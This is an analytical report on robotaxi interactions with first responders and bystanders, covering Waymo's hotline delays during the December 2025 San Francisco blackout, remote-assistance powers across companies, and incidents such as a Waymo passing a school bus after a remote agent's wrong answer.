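First responders from Austin and San Francisco complained to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, at a private meeting that WIRED reported in April 2026. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* summarises WIRED's report. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the regulators that her city was seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon". Officials also said that connecting to the company had taken up to three minutes. Jalopnik mistakenly places the Austin shooting in San Francisco, so readers comparing accounts could count one incident as two.

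San Francisco had made some of its evidence public two months earlier. During the power cut of 20 December 2025, city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's responder hotline in about five hours, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Responders recorded at least four incidents that day in which they moved immobilised robotaxis themselves. In one, outside the electricity substation where the outage had started, the first fire crew to arrive had to move a Waymo to make room for the units behind them.

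Austin's complaints are more about what the cars do at a scene. Holmes described a Waymo that entered a fire scene in October 2025, backed over a hose and got stuck on it when the hose filled with water. The Austin Chronicle reported that the city's dashboard had logged 248 incidents with driverless cars since 2023. These come from submissions that nobody has independently verified, and they include near misses and stalls as well as failures to obey police.

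The public evidence supports "persistent trouble" better than "backsliding". A rise in incidents could simply reflect more cars on the road. White's remark about July 2023 suggests that the hand-signal problem never went away. The hotline had also failed before the power cut. SFMTA recorded that on 8 June 2025 dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Carroll and her colleagues deal with these cars every week and may well have seen something get worse, but confirming that would require failure rates per trip or per emergency scene, which neither the cities nor Waymo has published.

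Jalopnik reports that Waymo told WIRED it had contacted San Francisco officials to establish clearer lines of communication. This responds to the complaint about reaching the company, but not to the one about cars that ignore a firefighter's signals.

#### Training

Waymo's main public response to such criticism is its training programme. The company says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person, at over 150 agencies, up from the 15,000 it claimed when it announced an outside review of the programme in 2024. It also offers a free online course, made with the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices. Its three modules introduce the cars, explain how to approach and interact with them, and cover rescuing passengers and disconnecting the battery, according to Smart Cities Dive.

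Training probably helped on Nueces Street, where the officer went straight to the QR code. But we can't tell from attendance how many of those 35,000 people could take over a car under pressure a year later, and training can't fix a hotline that no one answers. Jalopnik's writer, who has trained as a first responder, found the online slides a decent overview of the car but complained that they offered little help with a car that won't respond, beyond calling the number on its side.

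#### The TÜV SÜD review

Waymo can also cite the 2024 review by the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD. According to Waymo, TÜV SÜD assessed whether the first responder programme met the industry's best-practice guidelines, published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC-I-01-2024), and took part in closed-course tests. Waymo says TÜV SÜD confirmed in those tests that the ADS could recognise instructions from officers and handle an active accident scene.

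Conforming to the guidelines means Waymo has the protocols and outreach that the industry thinks a company should have. The closed-course tests go further, because they involved a car and a person giving it directions. But Waymo reports no test in which TÜV SÜD timed the hotline, flooded it with calls, or watched the cars at a live emergency. Its announcement also gives no pass rates or number of trials. Recognising one officer's signals on a test track is easier than handling the scene at Sixth and Guadalupe, where several cars were queued and ambulances waited behind them.

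The review also predates the incidents that Austin and San Francisco complained about. Waymo's fleet has grown and its software has changed since the review, so a 2024 result is weak evidence about whether performance has gotten worse in 2026. Repeating the tests with current software and adding an unannounced call to the hotline on a busy night would be more informative.

The regulator has since sided with the officials on the main point. AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA urges self-driving vehicle companies to address first-responder interference* reports that on 8 July 2026 the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told developers to deal quickly with driverless cars that interfere with responders. NHTSA said it had identified "a clear pattern" over several months, including cars that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. In his letter to the companies,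 Morrison rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the inability to detect and respond to them a "functional insufficiency". The agency planned to meet developers by the end of July to look for solutions.

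## How bystanders report a stuck or misbehaving vehicle

A passer-by who finds a robotaxi blocking the road has fewer ways to reach the company than a passenger or a police officer. Waymo runs a support line that anyone can ring, but its hotline and the QR code on its cars' windows are meant for first responders. People often call 911 instead, so their report has to go through a dispatcher, and perhaps an officer, before it reaches anyone who can deal with the car.

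### Phone lines, web forms and talking to the car

Waymo lists a public phone number for urgent problems on its web page *How can we help you?*, which also has a form for people who have been in or witnessed a collision involving one of its cars. In a July 2026 *Fact Brief*, San José Spotlight told residents they could call this number about a Waymo blocking a driveway or holding up traffic, then follow the phone menu to general support. The brief doesn't mention anyone getting a car moved this way.

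It also gives residents a second number, described only as going to Google. This is the hotline that Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) dedicates to police, fire departments and other first responders. A resident who calls it about a driveway could take up a line that a fire crew needs. Waymo asks hotline callers to name their agency, but the guide doesn't explain what staff do if a caller doesn't have one.

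Other public reporting channels are slower or assume that the caller is a customer. Waymo has a web form for feedback on its cars' driving, which is more useful after the event. In March 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly got stuck turning right at one junction in Culver City, California. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* advised viewers to tell the city's police or contact Waymo's support line through the app. A driver stuck behind the car who has never taken a Waymo would have to install the app first.

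Bystanders are less likely to get help by talking to the car. Waymo's staff can play recorded messages through the external speakers, such as "I can't move at the moment but help is on the way", according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's utilities regulator. The car can play some messages without staff, so a bystander who hears one can't be sure that a person knows about the problem. Another message invites police to speak to a representative at the front window, but Waymo lists no similar message for the public. After a collision, though, the front window rolls down so the other driver or someone else outside can talk to rider support, a Waymo representative told ATXtoday. Zoox (2025) gives a phone number in its interaction plan for police and other responders.

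San Francisco also takes reports through 311, its line for non-emergency city services. On the web form, *Report autonomous vehicle incidents*, witnesses give the time, the place and the company, or a description or licence plate if they don't know the company. In another version of the page, the city says it will review reports for data analysis but take no immediate action, and it tells anyone watching an incident in progress to call 911.

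### From 911 to the remote staff

When someone calls 911 about a Waymo stopped in a junction, the dispatcher needs to find out which car it is. Waymo's hotline asks for the car's number or plate, but a passer-by is unlikely to have noted either and may report only "a Waymo". If three identical white cars are standing at the junction, Waymo's staff can't tell from that description which one needs help.

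The dispatcher can then send an officer, call the hotline, or both. An officer takes time to arrive, and a blocked lane with nobody hurt will presumably wait behind more serious calls. Atlanta's police department has instructed its officers since May 2025 to call Waymo's hotline, according to Hoodline's *Atlanta cops get six page playbook for reining in waymo robotaxis* (2026). But an officer may still be slow to act. InsideEVs' *Atlanta Woman Gets Into a Car Accident—With a Waymo* describes a driver who spent an hour beside a freeway after a collision. She said it was the officer's first Waymo accident and that he had been in his car for 30 minutes working out what to do.

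Calling the hotline directly should be quicker if somebody answers, but KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* also reports that San Francisco's dispatchers couldn't count on that during the December 2025 blackout. Even when somebody answers, the dispatcher is describing a scene they can't see. If Waymo's staff ask whether there is room to reverse, the bystander who could have told them may have hung up and driven off.

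The exact location matters less once staff have identified the car, because they can look through its cameras. It matters again if the car needs a tow. Waymo doesn't share its stuck cars' exact locations with towing companies, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, and one tow operator described spending between ten minutes and an hour looking for the vehicle.

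A 911 dispatcher can recognise that several callers are reporting the same car, but calls to Waymo's support line are unlikely to appear in the dispatcher's records, and Waymo won't necessarily hear about every 911 call. Ten people could report the same car, some to 911 and others to Waymo, without the city or the company knowing the total.

Unlike a call to the company, a 911 call can bring someone with the authority to direct traffic and, with Waymo's permission, drive the car away. San Francisco's police have cleared stalled Waymos by phoning the company, calling a tow truck or moving the cars themselves. At a city hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management chief, objected that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance", according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo replied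 that responders had asked for the ability to move its cars and that it did not want this to become the default. However, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that officials told CNN officers are frequently called to stalled robotaxis.

### Fifty minutes at a traffic light

On 20 May 2026 Emily Offenkrantz, a Californian who posts comedy sketches on TikTok, uploaded a video from her car at a traffic light. She said she had just called 911 because she had been stuck for 50 minutes between two Waymos that wouldn't move. The light, she said, had turned green "probably" ten times. Wilson (2026) gives the fullest report in *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'*, on the car website Motor1.

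According to Offenkrantz, the dispatcher said someone had already called and an officer was on the way. One of the Waymos then started to reverse, and she feared it would hit another driver. Its movement opened a gap, and a woman from the car behind got out and guided her through.

Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Offenkrantz. The Nerd Stash also relied on her video. Wilson asked her and Waymo for comment and reported no reply from either. Guessing Headlights' *Woman Trapped by Two Rogue Waymo Robotaxis for Nearly an Hour* adds that the cars had cut her off, but its quoted caption differs from the one on her TikTok post, so I wouldn't put much weight on the added detail.

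Her two figures are hard to reconcile, because ten cycles in 50 minutes would mean five minutes per cycle, and most traffic lights repeat every one to three minutes. She may have lost count, or the wait may have felt longer than it was. Ten ordinary cycles would still have kept her waiting for 10 to 30 minutes.

The 50-minute figure also doesn't measure how long Waymo took to answer a report, because Offenkrantz called 911 near the end of her wait and nobody has published when the earlier caller called. We don't know whether the dispatcher contacted Waymo, whether the officer ever arrived, or whether the car backed up by itself or on advice from remote staff. The 911 log and Waymo's records would settle most of this.

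### Why people may not call

Offenkrantz captioned her video "Who can I yell at because what?", and other bystanders also seem not to have known whom to contact. Motor1 describes drivers stuck behind three Waymos in Atlanta who were unsure what to do next and filmed, laughed and swore at the cars. Commenters suggested that five men could lift the cars out of the way. Without a full record of calls, it's impossible to tell whether anyone in that queue called Waymo or the police.

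People may also assume that someone else has already called. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it should be strongest in a long queue of traffic, where everyone can see the same car. In Offenkrantz's case the assumption would have been correct. The assumption is most harmful when the car hasn't sent a request for help, because the company may then be relying on a witness to report the problem.

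Other bystanders may think the stop is normal. A car with its hazard lights on could be picking up a passenger, and if a car announces that help is on the way, people have a good reason not to call. This seems very plausible, but the published incidents can't show how common it is, because people who walk past without calling leave no record.

Some people report a problem and it continues anyway. In spring 2026, empty Waymos began driving into Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta, turning round and leaving. The visits increased over about two months until as many as 50 cars came through between 6 and 7 one morning, according to Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* (2026). Residents contacted Waymo and at first got no response. They also contacted the state transport department and local representatives, but that changed nothing. Somebody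 then put a child's plastic traffic sign at the entrance to keep the cars out, and eight Waymos got stuck trying to turn round.

Waymo later apologised and said it had fixed the routing with its fleet partner, but it didn't explain the cause. Each car had apparently driven down the street and back without difficulty, so probably nothing triggered a request for help. The problem was the number of cars, which the neighbours could count from their windows. Waymo could have spotted it with a check across the whole fleet, but either it had no such check or nobody acted on it in time.

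### What passers-by do for stuck delivery robots

Researchers have studied bystanders more closely around small pavement robots than around robotaxis. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), researchers ran a robot in busy places on and around a university campus for 15.5 hours and watched what people did when it became uncertain. Passers-by helped 29 times. The researchers interviewed 24 people who had engaged with the robot and 21 who had left without doing so.

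Counts at two of the sites give a rough estimate of how rare help was. On a pavement outside a faculty building, where about seven people passed each minute, 14 people engaged with the robot in 6.5 hours, or about one in 200 passers-by. On a main path to public transport, where about 28 people passed each minute, 10 engaged in 5.5 hours, or roughly one in 900. The robot got slightly less help per hour on the main path, even though four times as many people passed it there.

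Diffusion of responsibility would predict this result, but there are other possible explanations. People heading for a train may be in a hurry, and many of those counted may never have been near the robot when it was having trouble. The researchers also ran the study in several iterations, which differed between the sites. So the numbers don't prove that crowds make individuals less helpful, but they do suggest that people on a busy street won't necessarily call quickly.

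Commercial delivery robots are harder to study because researchers don't control them. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers walked alongside them in crowded city streets. They cite earlier work on people's willingness to help robots stuck in snow, which raised the possibility that robots could rely on spontaneous help when they fail. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) proposes having the robot ask for help playfully.

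If a passer-by frees a delivery robot from a snowdrift, it can carry on and nobody has to call the company. The operator might find the delay in the robot's data, but it will have no record of a call. Bystanders can't easily free a robotaxi, which weighs about two tonnes. The woman who guided Offenkrantz through the gap helped one driver get past the Waymos, which stayed where they were.

A Waymo won't drive with a door open, so a passenger who forgets to shut one can strand the car. Jalopnik mentions a $20 payment for closing a door, but a passer-by could do it for free in a few seconds. When one does, the car gets the human help it needed without anyone sending Waymo a request.

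### False reports and sabotage

Anyone can call a public support line, so some callers could lie about a car or exaggerate what it did. Waymo hasn't explained how it screens such calls. Its emergency guide describes only one check on callers, which verifies the identity of responders who want to drive a car away.

The car's own cameras are probably the best way to screen ordinary complaints. Waymo's staff can use the camera feeds to review a scene when a trip is interrupted, and could presumably do the same after a call. Jalopnik reported that when a passenger named Amina called support because pedestrians were blocking her Waymo, the agent told her that staff had already seen them through the cameras. Staff would soon recognize a prank call claiming that a moving car is stuck. A false claim about a danger the cameras can't see, such as a gas leak, would be harder to dismiss.

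The evidence that people interfere with the cars is much better than the evidence that they lie about them. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that in July 2023 the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel showed how to disable the two companies' cars by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. A passer-by who reported a car disabled this way as stuck would be telling the truth.

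Waymo says in its 2026 filing that a car that detects tampering with its external sensors will stop, or stay stopped, and alert rider support. Staff can also play a warning outside the car that the authorities are coming. They may therefore know about the tampering before any bystander calls. A bystander could still tell them, for example, that the person who put a cone on the car has left, and offer to remove it.

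## What remote staff can do once someone has called

The person who answers a call about a robotaxi often has little control over the car, because companies divide the work among staff who talk to people, staff who advise the ADS and crews who travel to the vehicle. A caller may reach a helpful person within seconds but still have to wait for someone else to act.

### Who takes the call and who can act on it

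A Waymo passenger's call goes to rider support, while remote assistance agents advise the car on its path. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, each agent's account includes only the features that the agent is certified to use. Someone certified to check whether a cabin is clean can't suggest a path around an obstacle without further training.

Waymo's Event Response Team handles the most complex tasks, so it is the best team for a caller with a serious problem to reach. About half of Waymo's remote agents are in the Philippines, and if a difficult case starts with one of them, a member of the team in the United States has to take over.

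It is unclear how rider support passes a call to any of these people, because Waymo's agents give advice when the ADS requests it, and a passenger's call is not such a request. Support could presumably alert the agent handling the car if the ADS has already requested advice, but otherwise there may be no session for anyone to join. The failed transfer that Tyler Crawford filmed in Austin may have happened at this step, while support was trying to find someone who could deal with a car on the wrong side of the road.

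Waymo can send some commands without the car first requesting help. The agent who spoke to Mike Johns in Scottsdale probably got his car to pull over. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo told its whole fleet in the area to pull over and park so that it could bring the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

A remote agent who wants to stop the car can't do so immediately and can only wait with the passenger while the ADS looks for somewhere to pull over. A more precise maneuver, such as reversing six feet to let an ambulance through, requires someone who can suggest a path and an ADS that accepts it.

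How much remote staff can help also depends on what they can see. Waymo's remote agents have live video from the exterior cameras. The company can also open live audio and video from the cabin, but says it does so only in "urgent circumstances", such as when riders hang out of the windows or climb into the driver's seat, InsideEVs reported. It is unclear whether rider support can see the road. If it can't, it has no way to check a passenger's report that the car is heading into oncoming traffic.

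Remote staff at other companies have different access. Motional's agents can see outside the car but not inside it. Zoox's can see and hear what the ADS detects and can see its planned actions, but they have no access to riders' personal information, so they presumably couldn't ring a passenger's phone. Tesla seems to have the shortest handover, because its remote operators can talk to riders and send commands to cars.

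### What each company's staff can do to the car

The letters to Markey allow a rough comparison of these powers in early 2026. The table leaves out Aurora, whose trucks carry freight.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Advise the ADS, change the car's path or destination, lock or unlock doors, reboot systems, nudge the car a short way forwards or backwards | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
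| Waymo | Answer questions from the ADS and suggest lanes or paths, which it may reject | No, though the Event Response Team can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph in one situation |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another, or direct it to a safe stop | No |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | No |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices, which the ADS must validate | No |
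| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input", which the ADS can override | No |

Tesla's remote staff have by far the widest powers. The company says direct driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to arrive. An operator may drive a car this way only after trying everything else. The car must be stationary or nearly stationary, the software first checks the connection and the vehicle's condition, and the automated driving system (ADS) must grant access.

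Those conditions make the power much less useful to a frightened passenger than it sounds. An operator couldn't have used it on the Tesla in Dallas that was looking for a place to stop beside 80 mph traffic, at least until the car had almost stopped by itself. If the ADS itself has failed, it may not be able to grant access. Rebooting the system might help, but Tesla doesn't explain in its letter what the car does during a reboot or how long one takes.

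Waymo's tool is narrower still, meant for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to creep forward a short distance at a fixed steering angle until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. It would have been little help on Nueces Street in Austin, where the Waymo had stopped sideways across a city street.

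If remote help fails, the only option left is to send someone. Motional may send field staff while the vehicle stays where it stopped. Waymo uses its own roadside team and local towing partners. According to Jalopnik, when a passenger leaves a door open, Waymo pays tow drivers through an app called Honk to close it, and also plays a message asking anyone nearby to do so.

### Why companies limit remote control

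The best argument for these limits is that video takes time to reach the operator and commands take time to return. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and information takes about that long to travel from Motional's vehicles to its agents. A car moving at 30 mph covers roughly 13 feet in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver would be steering from video of where the car used to be. At 2 mph it covers less than a foot, so the low speed caps at Tesla and Waymo make sense.

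Delay matters less for advice because the ADS can check it against what is in front of the car when the advice arrives. Zoox argues that its staff therefore don't have to respond in real time to prevent a collision. Markey's office found no research or federal standard on how much delay is dangerous when staff advise the car rather than drive it.

Remote control would also be a target for attackers. Interiano told Markey that Aurora designed its trucks not to accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither its own staff nor an intruder can drive one from elsewhere. The same restriction in a robotaxi would prevent a milder threat, a caller who tricks an agent into steering the car.

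Callers can also be honestly mistaken. A passenger who wants the car to go round a parked van may not have noticed the cyclist coming up beside it. An ADS that has detected the cyclist should refuse the manoeuvre even if an agent, rushed by an angry passenger, suggests it.

### When the caller is right and the ADS is wrong

The same refusal does harm when the passenger can see the situation better. In May 2026, Elliot Slade was about five minutes into a Waymo ride along Highway 101 in California when the car came to a construction zone. In *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026), Slade says the car tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and sped up. "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones," he said. Police followed the car.

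Suppose a passenger in that seat reaches rider support immediately and describes the cones perfectly. The car could still carry on, because the person on the line can't brake it. An agent might also see the cones on video, but would have no obvious way to correct the ADS unless it had requested advice. A request to pull over would leave the ADS, which had just driven through the cones, to choose a stopping place inside a work zone.

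An advice-only design therefore protects people when the ADS interprets the scene correctly and the remote agent doesn't, but obstructs them when the reverse is true. This would be worthwhile if the first situation were much more common, which it probably is for ordinary requests, since the agent is looking at a screen and the ADS has the car's full set of sensors. But people tend to call when the car is already doing something strange, which is when the ADS is most likely to be wrong.

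The companies could test this with records they already keep. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, and May Mobility adds all its agents' proposals to the vehicle's log. Those records should show how often the ADS rejected human advice, and a reviewer could judge whether each rejection was correct. None of the seven companies gave Markey such figures in the letters.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

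A remote agent without a steering wheel can still cause a dangerous manoeuvre. On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 am, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo stopped, as Texas law requires, and sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?"

A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past a school bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash.

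The Waymo raised this request itself, and it behaved better than the traffic around it until the agent replied. It was the first vehicle to stop. Five human drivers passed the bus illegally, four of them before the reply.

Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent's location makes Waymo's use of overseas staff an unlikely cause, but doesn't show whether the agent had a US licence. A slow connection isn't a convincing explanation either, because the stop arms were still extended when the car set off, and a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown much the same thing. The NTSB has not determined the cause, but the agent may have misread the image, had a poor view or answered too fast. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which might encourage quick answers.

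The ADS had sent the agent a question it could not reliably answer itself, so it had little to check the reply against. The bus driver or a parent on the pavement could have corrected the agent at once. But Waymo's agents typically reply within seconds, too quickly for anyone to find a phone number and get through.

The incident came a month after Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update how their software handles school buses. NHTSA has since opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether that fix was adequate, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

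It would be useful to know how many of the other violations also followed an answer from a remote agent. Like the car on 12 January, the cars in the defect the regulator describes passed buses after first slowing or stopping. A software update alone wouldn't fix the problem if staff gave wrong answers in several cases, but if 12 January was the only one, it is weak evidence of the quality of remote advice in general.

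### When the company calls the police

The company also asks the public emergency services for help. In the Austin "sleeper" calls, for example, a remote assistant dials 911 about a passenger who won't wake up.

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car out of the lane to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. The pause before the car moved seems right, given that a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023 when it pulled over before its remote staff could give any guidance.

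In July 2026 police in San Mateo, California, said they had caught two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from a Waymo. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the company's systems detected the behaviour, and that Waymo disabled the car and contacted the police. Staff who can do little about a car driving badly could evidently immobilise one because of what its passengers were doing. Keeping a working car parked is much easier than taking over from one that is driving badly on a motorway, though passengers may still find the contrast odd.

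#### The stop on Interstate 280

The most contentious calls are about cars that are simply stuck. In August 2025, a Waymo encountered slow traffic caused by a fire near Interstate 280 at Redwood City, south of San Francisco. It tried to use the emergency lane to pass the queue and got stuck there, according to Blasting News' *Waymo, robotaxi in panne* (2026). Remote assistance couldn't get it moving, and someone, presumably from Waymo, called 911.

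A California Highway Patrol officer drove the car to a car park, where a Waymo worker took charge of it. This was about 30 minutes after the call, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026). Both articles are short Italian summaries that appear to rely on other outlets' reporting, so the details need some caution. Neither explains why remote advice failed. The ADS may have rejected a reasonable path, or perhaps nobody could find one to suggest.

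Waymo's 2 mph tool probably wouldn't have helped, even if staff had it by then, because it is meant for moving a car onto the shoulder and this car seems to have been there already. A Tesla operator with permission to drive at 10 mph might have done more if the ADS granted access, but driving slowly along a motorway shoulder near a fire is also risky.

The car lacked a driver but was not broken down in the usual sense. The highway patrol officer was able to drive it away while the patrol was dealing with a fire.

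One of the two articles counts at least six cases in which first responders moved a stuck Waymo, apparently including the one on I-280, while the other counts at least six besides I-280. San Francisco alone recorded at least four during the December power cut, and Nueces Street and I-280 bring that to at least six. Waymo declined to give its own figure.

### Who should move a stuck Waymo

At a hearing about the power cut on 2 March 2026, San Francisco's supervisors, the members of the city's legislature, took up Mary Ellen Carroll's complaint about "default roadside assistance". Carroll told them the arrangement was not tenable, Futurism reported. She objected to the physical work of moving the cars, on top of the trouble her staff had had getting through to the company.

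Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked Waymo how it would keep responders free to help people in a crisis. Sam Cooper, a Waymo incident response specialist, replied that 1,000 San Francisco responders had taken the company's online training. Mahmood said Waymo seemed to be offering responders better training for roadside work it still expected them to do. His colleague Alan Wong said responders should not act as AAA, the American motoring club that rescues stranded drivers.

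Mahmood had a point. Training makes each takeover quicker but does not reduce the number of takeovers, and might increase it if officers who know the procedure use it before trying anything else.

Waymo later said that responders had asked for the ability to move its cars, which was a better reply than the one it gave at the hearing. The company added that it would rather have a car leave the lane by itself when it can. Responders have good reason to want the option of moving a car themselves. On Nueces Street, an officer was already beside the car and could clear the road faster than any crew Waymo might have sent.

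The stop on I-280 is harder to defend in this way. Someone had to call the highway patrol out because Waymo couldn't move its own car, and no officer was already there trying to clear the way for an ambulance. An officer who wants to be able to move a robotaxi in an emergency may not be willing to be sent to one whenever remote assistance fails.

Waymo can also argue that its own crews move most of the stuck cars. During the power cut, its roadside team moved dozens, and first responders moved only some of the rest. Ordinary motorists also call the police when they break down in a dangerous place, and a company shouldn't leave a car in a live lane for an hour to avoid asking the highway patrol for help. The fairest test is probably whether Waymo has enough staff nearby to reach a stuck car before the police would.

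Waymo hasn't released the figures needed to apply that test. It told the hearing that it had improved its ability to bring in extra staff during a crisis, but gave no numbers. It has also declined to say how large its roadside team is or how it would provide the same cover in the roughly 20 more cities where it plans to operate.

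## How fast calls are answered, and what the law requires

The hardest public test of Waymo's remote staffing came on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, robotaxis stopped at junctions and sent requests for help, and the city's emergency dispatchers waited on hold with Waymo. Since 1 July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

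### The blackout

Fortune (2025) reported that the power cut hit 130,000 homes and businesses. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, and Waymo's cars handled the failures for about five hours. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's robotaxi services, that its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it may cross, and it doesn't move until someone replies.

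At about 5 pm, these confirmation requests rose far above their usual number. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars sat at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo doesn't explain the timing. The sun had just set, and one guess is that this made the junctions harder for the cars to interpret. Waymo had begun calling cars back at around 3 pm, but only because its own facilities had lost power. It suspended its rides at about 5:55 pm.

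Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, an average of about two each. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both mistook stops for cars when they reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly reported nearly 1,600 stops.

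Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to move the other cars. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two. The city counted at least four moved by first responders and thought that was probably too low, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

Waymo warns against treating the 1,593 stops as a measure of disruption. The CPUC defines such a stop as one in which a car stands for at least 120 seconds and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says the total may include cars that were only held up by traffic or other drivers, and that it can't always tell whether the help was necessary. It also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dead signal, there would have been more than four successful crossings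 for each stop.

These are fair points, but the totals don't show how long the cars stood or where. A car that waited two minutes at the kerb counts the same as one that blocked a bus for 40 minutes. The CPUC had asked about duration, but Waymo's answer didn't include it. According to SFCTA, the company also declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

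According to city records, SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents that people had reported between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so refusing new rides did not quickly clear the streets.

Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argued that clearing such a jam could require freeing particular cars first. That is hard to do if remote assistants handle each car separately.

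### On hold with Waymo

The dispatchers' 31 calls to Waymo's hotline took a total of two hours and 36 minutes, an average of about five minutes per call. The longest took 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged about three and a half. SFMTA says the dispatchers spent a large majority of this time on hold but has no exact breakdown. KTVU reported the whole 53 minutes as a wait before anyone answered, which is more than the city's record supports.

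A five-minute hold that might be tolerable on an airline's customer line can be too long during a fire. That evening, dispatchers sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 pm. At 5:32 and again at 5:37, they told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A fire unit then found a Waymo blocking the whole street. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Mayor Daniel Lurie, who was at the emergency management department, had the number of Waymo's chief executive, which few dispatchers have. At 5:46, instead of waiting for the hotline, he texted the chief executive that a Waymo car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). He kept texting locations for three hours.

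That evening, a disabled Waymo also held up an ambulance on its way to a patient near Natoma Street and 7th Street. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 pm to ask Waymo to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when the company's field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. Somebody at Waymo had apparently taken the first request, so a quicker answer might not have saved much time. The crew needed a person to come and move the car. The city's account doesn't explain why nobody at the scene took manual control, as firefighters did at the substation.

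Passengers struggled to get through too. Transport Topics reported that one stranded rider, Riva, tried customer support for about three minutes, gave up because other passengers' calls had overwhelmed it, and walked the last couple of blocks home. The CPUC asked Waymo whether passengers had been in the stopped cars. Waymo described how it helps riders leave a car that can't continue, but didn't say how many riders had been in the stopped cars.

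### Why everyone calls at once

On an ordinary day, robotaxis run into problems such as a set of cones independently of one another, but a blackout gives hundreds of them the same problem within minutes. Each car that stops to wait for help then leads to more requests from the people around it. The passenger taps Support, a driver stuck behind the car calls 311 or 911, and a fire crew that can't get past asks a dispatcher to try the hotline.

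The blackout also put more emergency crews on the road, which made it more likely that one would meet a stopped Waymo. San Francisco's 911 centre took 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than usual, and the fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% above its average. Most of these calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. Firefighters had to free people from lifts and check alarms that the power cut had set off.

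The longer a car is stopped in the road, the more people call about it, and some call twice, as city staff did about the ambulance.

According to SFCTA, Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had delayed answers on the first responder hotline as well. Requests from cars shouldn't have slowed down a hotline with dedicated staff, so the two services probably shared some people, or hotline staff had to wait for colleagues who were busy with the cars.

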